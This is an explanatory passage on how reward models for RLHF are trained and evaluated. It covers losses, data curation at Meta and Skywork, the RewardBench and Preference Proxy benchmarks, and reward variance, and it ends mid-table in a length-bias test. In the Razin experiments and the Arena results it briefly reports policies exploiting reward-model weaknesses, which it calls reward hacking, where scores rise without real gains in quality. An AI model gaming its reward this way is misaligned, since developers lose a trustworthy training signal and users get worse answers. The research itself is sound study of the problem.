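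Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the ranking given by the true reward. It can therefore be trained with objectives other than Bradley-Terry, including ones that use ordinary binary classifiers. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups that varied the amount, quality and pairing of the annotations. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning the size of the differences between rewards also matters, because they are weighed against the KL penalty.

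Mistakes that annotators share, however, carry over to the scorer. If most of them skim the long answer, like its tone and fail to notice that it leaves Jane out, the scorer will learn to rate the long answer higher, and more labels of the same kind will reinforce the error.

Wrong labels also have more influence as training proceeds. When the scorer puts the better answer 5 points ahead, the loss gradient with respect to that gap has a magnitude of 0.007 for a correct label and 0.993 for a wrong one, which is 148 times as large. At that gap, one wrong label in 100 outweighs the other 99 combined. This keeps the scorer from becoming too certain, as long as it has to treat similar pairs alike. A large network can instead memorise the mislabelled pair as an exception.

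### Why training usually stops after one or two epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the network, so the loss on new pairs can fall only if the network has learned patterns that recur across pairs. In later epochs, the network can also lower the loss by memorising particular pairs, including mislabelled ones.

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model for one epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly led to overfitting, with clearly worse loss on held-out data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta also stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls one epoch common practice but lists several projects that got strong results with two or more, and its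 developers tried one, two and three. Skywork used two for its first models.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, found that its reward models usually needed one or two epochs before accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, and that this accuracy had not dropped significantly after five. This is compatible with the warnings because OpenAI was looking at the loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a scorer puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.5, the loss is 0.97. If further training widens the gap to 5, the loss rises to 5.01, but the pair still counts as one error. A scorer can therefore keep its accuracy while becoming far too confident in its mistakes, which would affect a policy trained on its scores.

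*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes a way to train for longer. After each epoch, the method moves every label towards the scorer's predicted probability. A label of 1 might become 0.8 if the scorer gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.6. Common comparisons change the scores a good deal before their labels soften, while rare ones change them little. The method relies on the early scorer being roughly right, since its predictions gradually replace the human choices.

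### The margin in Llama 2

The ordinary loss treats every choice alike, even though annotators may find one choice obvious and another close to a coin toss. Meta asked its annotators to say whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered "unsure"). It then subtracted a margin m from the score difference:

L = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, r′) − m)

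Meta tried two sets of margins. The smaller set was 1 for "significantly better", then 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for progressively weaker preferences. The larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the preferred response scores 1.2, the rejected one scores 0.4 and the rating is "significantly better", the loss is 0.371 without a margin, 0.798 with the small margin and 2.305 with the large one. With a margin, training on the pair keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well beyond the margin.

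The gain was modest. This table from the appendix of *Llama 2* gives the helpfulness model's accuracy in per cent on held-out pairs.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and a larger margin had a stronger effect. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and suggested more work on calibration. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the data grew. It still gave less weight to close calls by filtering out pairs with similar responses. For some prompts, annotators also improved the chosen response by editing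 it, which gave a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also found no alternative that improved on the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma scorer with eight losses and compared the results on RewardBench. The plain loss averaged 93.8%, and a version that emphasises difficult pairs averaged 93.6%. A hinge loss, which demands a fixed minimum gap between scores, averaged 93.3%, and a squared-error loss, which aims for a fixed gap, averaged 92.3%. Most of these differences are too small to show which pairwise loss is best, but they give little reason to replace the simplest one.

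### Yes/no classifiers

The eighth loss in Skywork's comparison, cross-entropy, did much worse. It is the usual loss for a classifier that answers a yes/no question about one text at a time.

To train a toxicity filter, for example, annotators label individual texts as toxic or not. The network produces one number z and converts it into a probability p = σ(z) that the text is acceptable. The loss is −log p if the text is acceptable and −log(1 − p) if it is toxic. This is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry loss, but applied to a single score instead of the difference between two. Adding 5 to every z would therefore change the loss, and z = 0 always means even odds.

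In its comparison, Skywork labelled every chosen response "yes" and every rejected one "no". For the apple answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the two losses add up to 1.18. Adding 5 to both scores keeps the answers in the same order but raises the total loss to 5.41, because the scorer now gives the rejected answer a high probability of being good.

This method averaged 87.6% on RewardBench, against 93.8% for the Bradley–Terry loss. It scored much lower on ordinary chat, at 74.9% against 95.8%, but was the best of the eight methods on safety, at 94.0% against 92.0%. This pattern is consistent with what the labels mean in each category. Whether a response gives dangerous instructions is close to a yes/no question, but in chat "rejected" often just means that the other response was better. A good chat response can therefore be labelled "no" for one prompt while a mediocre one is labelled "yes"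 for another.

Developers can still use a yes/no classifier as a reward, but they have to choose between its probability p that a response is acceptable and the corresponding log-odds z. The probability saturates, so it hardly changes once it is close to 0 or 1. For example, two responses with log-odds of 4 and 8 have probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, a difference of 0.018. With β at 0.1, making the second response just 20% more probable than at the start of training would incur a KL penalty about as large as that gain. Log-odds of −8 and −4 give probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.018, so a policy whose responses are all toxic gets almost no signal that some are less bad. The log-odds differ by 4 in both cases.

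The Llama 2 reward models passed their scores through a sigmoid, which turned them into probabilities. For a similar reason, Meta converted these back into log-odds before reinforcement learning, then rescaled them to a standard mean and spread. *Llama 2* reports that the rescaling made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty. The yes/no reward in *RLBFF* is also a log-odds value.

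Log-odds have their own weakness, since they have no upper limit. The classifier is more confident about a response with log-odds of 8 than one with 4, but the higher-scoring response may be no better. The toxicity labels do not distinguish between degrees of acceptability, and both apple answers would easily pass a toxicity filter.

### OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model

OpenAssistant trained its 2023 DeBERTa classifier on four public datasets. The table gives their sizes as Meta counted them when it used the same datasets for Llama 2, and the accuracy OpenAssistant reports on held-out pairs.

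| Dataset | Comparisons | What the chosen response represents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, from OpenAI | 13,333 | The answer that people preferred, among answers written with the help of web pages | 61.6% |
| Summaries, from OpenAI | 176,625 | The short summary that people preferred | 71.5% |
| Anthropic's conversations | 166,353 | The reply that people found more helpful or less harmful | 69.3% |
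| Synthetic GPT-J pairs | 33,139 | One of two machine-written answers, with no human comparison | 99.9% |

Each dataset rewards different qualities. The summaries average 35 tokens for source texts of about 336, so a good one has to select and compress. WebGPT answers average 189 tokens, and a good one explains something and is consistent with its sources. The scorer does not receive the web pages, so it cannot check an answer against them. That may be one reason its accuracy on WebGPT is so close to the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic's data combines two aims, and a refusal can win a comparison for harmlessness but would usually lose one for helpfulness.

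Near-perfect accuracy on the synthetic pairs is suspicious. OpenAssistant thinks the chosen and rejected answers probably differ in some surface pattern that makes them trivial to tell apart. An obvious candidate is authorship. If one model wrote the chosen answers and a weaker one, such as GPT-J (an open model from 2021), wrote the rejected ones, then the label records which model wrote the text. The scorer could identify the author from characteristic phrases, typical length or the way an answer breaks off, without assessing the content.

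The results for other encoders support this explanation. Five models, including a much smaller DeBERTa, all scored between 99.8% and 99.9% on the synthetic pairs, but between 66.8% and 73.3% on the summaries. If the synthetic pairs had required judgement, the models' scores on them should have differed more.

The synthetic pairs also inflate the classifier's average accuracy, which is 75.5% over all four datasets but 67.4% without them. They probably influence training less than their number suggests, because a pair produces almost no gradient once the scorer separates its two answers by a wide gap. Until then, however, they train the scorer to reward one author's style, which would not help with the apples example, where a polished answer can be wrong.

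Adding a dataset to the classifier's training improved its accuracy mostly on that dataset. An earlier version, OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large*, was trained without Anthropic's conversations and judged 55.6% of them correctly. The later version, which was trained on them, judged 69.3% correctly, while its accuracy on the other three datasets changed by less than one point. *Llama 2* reports a similar pattern in Meta's tests. The classifier scored 67.7% to 71.7% on Anthropic's data and the summaries, but only 53.4% to 55.0% on Meta's own comparisons and a dataset of Reddit posts, neither of which it had trained on.

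### Llama 2's separate models for helpfulness and safety

Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches. An annotator wrote a prompt, received two responses from different versions of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was. Some annotators followed helpfulness guidelines, and others followed safety guidelines, which told them to write prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses. Meta added about 1.5 million public comparisons, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

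When somebody asks for instructions to build a bomb, a detailed reply is helpful but a refusal is safe, and a single score cannot reward both. Meta therefore trained two LLaMA scorers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both started from versions of its chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they were scoring.

Half of the helpfulness reward model's training data was Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and the other half came from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets. The safety reward model's training data was 90% Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Including the helpfulness comparisons improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe, where the preference depended on something other than safety.

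The safety data favours safe responses partly because Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. Meta reasoned that people would also find the safer response better, so the scorer never trained on examples of the opposite choice. In 18% of the remaining pairs only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were safe and in 35% neither was.

| Scorer | Meta's safety comparisons | Meta's helpfulness comparisons |
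|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

These averages hide large differences between easy and difficult pairs. The safety model was right in 94.3% of safety comparisons when annotators had rated the chosen response significantly better, but in only 55.3% when they had rated it negligibly better or were unsure. Close pairs also became more common from batch to batch, because as the chat model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good responses.

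Meta also trained the safety model to make a yes/no judgement, adding an auxiliary loss to the comparisons so that it learned to separate safe from unsafe responses. This loss makes a fixed threshold, such as a probability of 0.5, meaningful. It raised the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, but raised accuracy on pairs only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

During reinforcement learning, the policy received the safety score if the prompt was tagged as a possible risk or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. In Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but they included only 55% of all unsafe responses. Both apple answers would normally receive helpfulness scores, so whether the correct one scored higher would depend on the helpfulness comparisons.

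### Skywork-Reward

Skywork's first reward models, from 2024, used far less data. Liu and colleagues cut about 378,000 public preference pairs to about 82,000, then trained a LLaMA scorer and a Gemma scorer on the smaller set for two epochs.

| Source | Pairs | Labelled by | Chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | ArmoRM | The highest-scoring of five responses over the lowest-scoring |
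| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 | A sound response over a well-formed one with a specific error |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People | The response with the higher helpfulness rating |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People | A refusal if the request is harmful, an answer if it is harmless |

OffsetBias is the most relevant source for the two apple answers. Its rejected responses look good but contain a mistake, as the long answer does, so a scorer that relies on polish gets these pairs wrong during training and has to learn to reward something else. WildGuardMix includes harmless requests because a scorer trained only on harmful ones could get every pair right by always preferring refusals.

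Magpie accounts for 73% of the pairs, and these train the scorer to give high scores to whatever ArmoRM scores highly. A language model wrote both the prompts and the responses, and ArmoRM, rather than a person, labelled the better response in each pair. Liu and colleagues also used ArmoRM's scores to choose which pairs to keep, taking the top 30% in mathematics and in programming and 10% of the rest, so half of the remaining Magpie pairs concern mathematics. ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, so they suspected a bias and subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the scores of weaker models' responses before selecting pairs. The correction changed which pairs they kept but not which response in a pair was labelled as better.

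The smaller dataset gave better results on RewardBench. The LLaMA scorer reached 92.5% when trained on the selected pairs, 91.8% on all 378,000 and 86.9% on an older public collection of 700,000. The Gemma scorer reached 93.8%, 92.6% and 88.1% on the same three datasets. Most of the improvement over the older collection came from changing the sources, and filtering added about a percentage point.

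RewardBench's maintainers then found that about 5,000 of Skywork's training prompts overlapped with prompts in the test. The older collection contained about 15,000 such prompts. After Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs from Skywork's data and trained again, the scores rose slightly, to 93.1% and 94.3%, so the overlap had evidently not inflated the averages.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

For the second generation, in 2025, Skywork instead gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Liu and colleagues again used the plain Bradley–Terry loss and focused on checking the labels.

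In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by having it executed. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. Skywork then trained a reward model, tested it against the human labels, and searched the unchecked pool for up to eight pairs similar to each one the model got wrong. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples included in their prompts. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

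The second stage was automated. Skywork could keep a pair without further checks if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label, and otherwise used language models to judge the pair. Another filter kept a pair if its label matched the choices of a reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs and at least one other judge.

The experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest that the checking mattered more than the quantity. With an early version of the data, 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model at all. In a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The way people worked made a large difference too:

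- Annotators who had only the conversation and the two responses improved the average by 0.4 points.
- With a description of the task and of the qualities to look for, they improved it by 1.1 points.
- With the full procedure, including search engines and other tools, they improved it by 3.2 points.

A reader may well miss that the long apple answer leaves Jane out unless they have to check the result.

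The older and newer LLaMA scorers share the same 8-billion-parameter starting model and the same loss, so most of the rise in average score across seven benchmarks, from 69.1% to 85.8%, must come from the data. The starting model still affects the scorer's judgements. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found lasting differences between scorers built from different base models but trained on identical pairs.

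Skywork also reversed the labels of the pairs it had discarded and trained an experimental model on these and the 26 million it had kept. The average score rose further, to 88.6%. Many of the discarded labels were probably wrong, because reversing them should have hurt the model if most had only been uncertain.

Training on the 26 million pairs rewards the scorer for agreeing with the annotators' procedure, as far as the intermediate reward models and language models learned it. The automatic stage is weakest when a pair's label is wrong and the reward model makes the same mistake. If a public dataset labels the long apple answer as better because of its tone, and the first-stage reward model scores it higher too, the pair can enter the training set without anyone checking the division.

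## What benchmark accuracy shows and what it leaves out

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the model gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy is easy to measure and reveals severe failures, but it is a weaker guide to how good a policy trained on the scores will be.

### RewardBench

Many of the scores quoted so far come from RewardBench. Developers had previously tested reward models mostly on held-out data from earlier RLHF projects, where annotators disagree so often that accuracy levels off between 60% and 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) instead built RewardBench from 2,985 pairs in which one response is worse for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. They describe it in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*.

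| Section | Pairs | Chosen response over rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong chatbot's answer over a weaker one's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly an answer to the request over a similar-looking answer to a slightly different one |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal over a harmful answer, or an answer over a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct solution or program over one with an error |

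A pair counts as right if the chosen response scores higher, however small the gap. Scores of 13.69 and −9.19 count the same as scores of 0.02 and 0.01. Random guessing gets 50% in every subset.

Some pairs are much harder than others. Some of the Chat pairs compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca, a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model. In Chat Hard, a rejected answer to the apples question might correctly give the number of apples Jane had before sharing them.

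UltraRM-13b, an openly released classifier, strongly preferred compliance in safety tests. It was right in 94.8% of the pairs in which a harmless question contained alarming words and deserved an answer, but in only 18.0% of the pairs that compared a refusal with dangerous content. Averaging over the whole safety section hides this preference and makes its choices look random.

### RewardBench 2

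By 2025 the best reward models scored above 90% on RewardBench. The Allen Institute for AI, which had led work on that benchmark, built a harder one with 1,865 prompts. According to *RewardBench 2*, about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The responses come from 20 models, except for a few written by people.

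In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the scorer gets the prompt correct only if it scores the right response highest. Suppose it gives the short, correct apple answer 2.1, the long, wrong one 2.4, and the other two wrong answers 0.3 and −1.0. The right answer outscores two of the three wrong ones, but the prompt still counts as an error. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

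The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outranks every wrong one. With three of each, a random order would do this once in 20 attempts. The other part depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This matters because a policy trained on a scorer that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would needlessly lose variety.

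The table gives each domain's results for two scorers built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: Skywork's second-generation model and one that the benchmark's developers trained themselves.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Skywork | Allen Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors, according to two language models | 84.6 | 74.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 44.4 |
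| Mathematics | 183 | Correct final answer | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should decline | 96.7 | 89.6 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 90.7 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | 81.2 | 76.4 |
| Average of the domains | | | 84.1 | 72.8 |

Fein and colleagues report higher averages for the same two models, 89.4% and 79.8%. Much of the difference probably comes from weighting every prompt equally instead of every domain. Weighted by prompt, the averages from the table rise to 88.7% and 78.7%, because the large Safety and Focus domains are easy for both models. Other researchers change the set of prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which asks language models to pick the best of four responses, leaves out Ties and reserves 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts for developing its method. Scores reported under the same benchmark name are therefore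 not always comparable across papers.

### OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model on both benchmarks

The DeBERTa classifier does badly on both benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues report these results, in per cent, for it and four other scorers. The overall figure also includes older preference datasets, which together count half as much as a section.

| Scorer | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
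|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 | 54.3 |
| PairRM, also DeBERTa | 90.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 | 59.2 |
| OpenLLaMA scorer, 3 billion parameters | 81.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 48.8 |
| Ziya-LLaMA scorer, 7 billion | 86.9 | 46.1 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3, 8 billion | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 89.0 |

The overall accuracy of 54.3% is close to chance, but it hides differences between sections. Accuracy on Chat Hard was 22.8%, far below chance, so the scorer was consistently rewarding something that the wrong responses had more of. Reversing all its choices in that section would raise accuracy there to 77.2%.

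The reasoning score shows the same pattern. Mathematics and programming each make up half of it. The programming pairs often differ by only one or two tokens, so a weak scorer might well get about 50% on them. An overall score of 34.0% would then mean it got only 18% of the mathematics pairs right. Those pairs set a reference solution against a language model's faulty attempt, and the scorer may have given higher scores to the model's writing style. Length is another possible reason, because Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that chosen responses would be no longer than rejected ones. They acknowledge that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain such misleading cues.

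Fein and colleagues measured the DeBERTa model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 26.4%. Guessing among four responses would give 25%, and the sampling error is about one percentage point, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model gave right responses an average score of 0.514 and wrong ones 0.509, a gap about as large as the margin of error.

### Architecture, size, data and year

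The gap between 26.4% and 89.4% does not by itself show that encoders make poor reward models, because Skywork's scorer is also two years newer and about 17 times as large, started from a chat model, and learned from far more comparisons. Other results allow a rough estimate of how much some of these differences matter.

- **Data.** Skywork's 2025 LLaMA scorer, which differs from the 2024 one mainly in its data, scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, against 73.1% for the older one.
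- **Size.** Skywork also trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on its 2025 data. Fein and colleagues measured 69.8% for the one with 0.6 billion parameters and 85.4% for the one with 8 billion.
- **Starting model.** Skywork's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA scorer, trained on the same pairs as the Qwen3 model of that size, scored 4 points higher.

The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. The OpenLLaMA scorer is a decoder with about seven times as many parameters as DeBERTa, yet it did worse on RewardBench overall, so being a large decoder was not enough among early scorers. TinyRM, a newer encoder, did far better than OpenAssistant's model on the same benchmark, but it takes both responses in one input. The small Qwen3 scorer is close to DeBERTa in size and scores 43 points higher on RewardBench 2, but it had far more preference data and a more recent starting model. A fair test would train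 DeBERTa on Skywork's 26 million pairs, which none of these comparisons does.

RewardBench 2 also reports controlled experiments with scorers trained for the study. Skywork's older data helped most with focus and safety, while a preference collection from the institute's Tulu project helped more with factuality. Combining the two gave the best average for every starting model. In mathematics, the starting model mattered much more than the data. Scorers built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 outperformed those built on 70-billion-parameter LLaMA models, which is consistent with Qwen's strength in mathematics. A scorer that cannot do the division in the apples problem is unlikely to learn it from preference pairs.

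### Accuracy and best-of-n selection

There is fairly good evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model will perform in best-of-n selection. In RewardBench 2, one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the responses it scored highest. The average quality of those responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's benchmark score, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

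Scores in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. Factuality scores correlated most strongly with the results overall. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation is therefore less useful to a developer choosing between two models near the top.

### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

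The same developers used 17 reward models to train the Tulu model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced poor policies. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so extra accuracy above a moderate level brought almost no benefit.

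Some of the most accurate reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did much worse and often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tulu policy start from the same pretrained LLaMA network, but Meta and the Allen Institute trained them differently afterwards. A shared base model was evidently not enough to make the reward model effective. Results also fell when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the policy was then trained on Tulu's prompts. The developers found the same gap when they repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty.

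*RewardBench 2* therefore recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. This advice is based on results from one policy, and a mismatch between the starting models of the policy and the reward model is not always harmful. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the LLaMA-based Skywork classifier greatly improved the conversation scores of a policy with 4 billion parameters, although the two cannot have shared a starting model because the classifier's had 8 billion. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models' preferences for particular models' writing styles may explain part of the effect.

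### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a different benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which uses human votes on the trained policies as its standard. The benchmark combines 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers. Each of these prompts has 32 responses, all from the same language model.

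The second set resembles best-of-n and reinforcement learning, where a scorer compares attempts by the same policy. This set is much harder than RewardBench. Skywork's first LLaMA scorer, which reached 92.5% on RewardBench, ranked the correct response above the incorrect one in only 61% of these pairs, and its accuracy on programming problems was 52%.

To see what this meant for trained policies, Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the responses. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with a response from a randomly drawn rank, as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train nine policies, one on each reward model's pairs. They put these policies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified models and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

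| Reward model | Correct response ranked higher | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70 billion parameters | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene, 8 billion | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3, 8 billion | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 1189 |
| No further training | | 1178 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2, 27 billion | 56% | 1173 |
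| InternLM2, 20 billion | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 61% | 1172 |

The four lowest-scoring policies did no better than the untrained model, but each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so they were not clearly worse either. The best policy scored 38 points above the untrained model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. Both Skywork reward models had been among the leaders on RewardBench, yet voters did not prefer the policies trained on their choices to the untrained model. Among these nine strong reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final Arena scores.

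Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena results. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and those results. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

These correlations are uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is statistically compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the most predictive measures after comparing many. The votes used for prediction and the votes used as the outcome came from the same website, so the result partly shows that a scorer that agrees with Arena voters produces policies that Arena voters like. Several of the researchers had helped develop the Athene models, which ranked highest. The negative result for RewardBench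 comes from the same small sample, but it does show that a lead of a few points on that benchmark is a poor reason to choose one strong scorer over another.

### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, although this matters in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation with reward variance. For a prompt x, it is

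Var(x) = the average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² over responses y drawn from the policy

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero, even if their order is perfect.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to the apples question equally often: the short correct answer, the long wrong one and a bare "5".

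| | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer | "5" | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | | |
| Scorer A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Scorer B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0.187 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number, and a higher number makes the answer more probable. A training step changes that number by the learning rate × the answer's probability × (its reward − the average reward). With a learning rate of 1, scorer A raises the correct answer's number by 1/3 × 0.01, or 0.003, and scorer B raises it by 1/3 × 0.6, or 0.2. After one step with scorer A, the correct answer's probability rises from 33.3% to 33.4% and average true quality rises from 0.400 to 0.401. With scorer B, they rise to 40.3% and 0.461. The policy improves much faster with the less accurate scorer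 because that scorer's one mistake is between two bad answers, and it scores the good answer far above both.

With a KL penalty, training the policy for longer would not make scorer A work as well as scorer B. Under the best policy for that penalty, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, the correct answer has a probability of 36.7% with scorer A and above 99.9% with scorer B.

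In this example, a developer could multiply scorer A's scores by 50. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale for this reason. Rescaling helps less when a scorer rates nonsense at −10 and every sensible answer at about 0.5, because its scores vary widely over a mixed dataset but hardly at all over the answers a competent policy writes.

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to Var^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. It applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. They also proved, for simple policies like the one in the example, that training with a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The proofs assume exact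 gradients and very small training steps, so the researchers also tested the idea on real language models.

They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of its responses. They also trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mix of Pythia's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In addition, they used a version of ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. The table shows three of the five trained reward models and both versions of ArmoRM.

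| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

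The perfectly accurate scorer, whose scores were squeezed to have little variance, improved true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models also raised true quality more than ArmoRM did. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the design, since the researchers deliberately included the perfect scorer with little variance.

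The reward model's accuracy became more important as training continued. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. The reward model with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses and low accuracy on Pythia's worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. A benchmark that uses responses from models other than Pythia could have ranked it first among the five.

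In another experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model also depended on the policy being trained. They used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4% to 90.9%, to train several Pythia and LLaMA policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the rewards it gave rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise to match. The most accurate reward model was not always the best either. This dependence on the policy could also help explain the mismatch in the Tulu experiments, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical responses well and another's hardly at all.

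Developers can check for this before a long training run by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy they intend to train. They can measure the variance of the scores without labels, but measuring accuracy on the same responses requires people or a reliable checker to judge which ones are better.

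## Length, hedging, answer position and agreement with the user

Benchmark accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not why. A controlled test can find a cause by changing one feature of a response, such as its length, while keeping the answer the same. Fein and colleagues ran such tests on OpenAssistant's DeBERTa classifier, the Allen Institute's Llama reward model, and Skywork's second-generation Llama and Qwen3 reward models.

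### Length

In the GSM8K length test introduced earlier, each scorer compares an incorrect solution with a concise correct one and with a padded version of the correct one, all written by the same Llama model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the correct solution scored higher.

| Scorer | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
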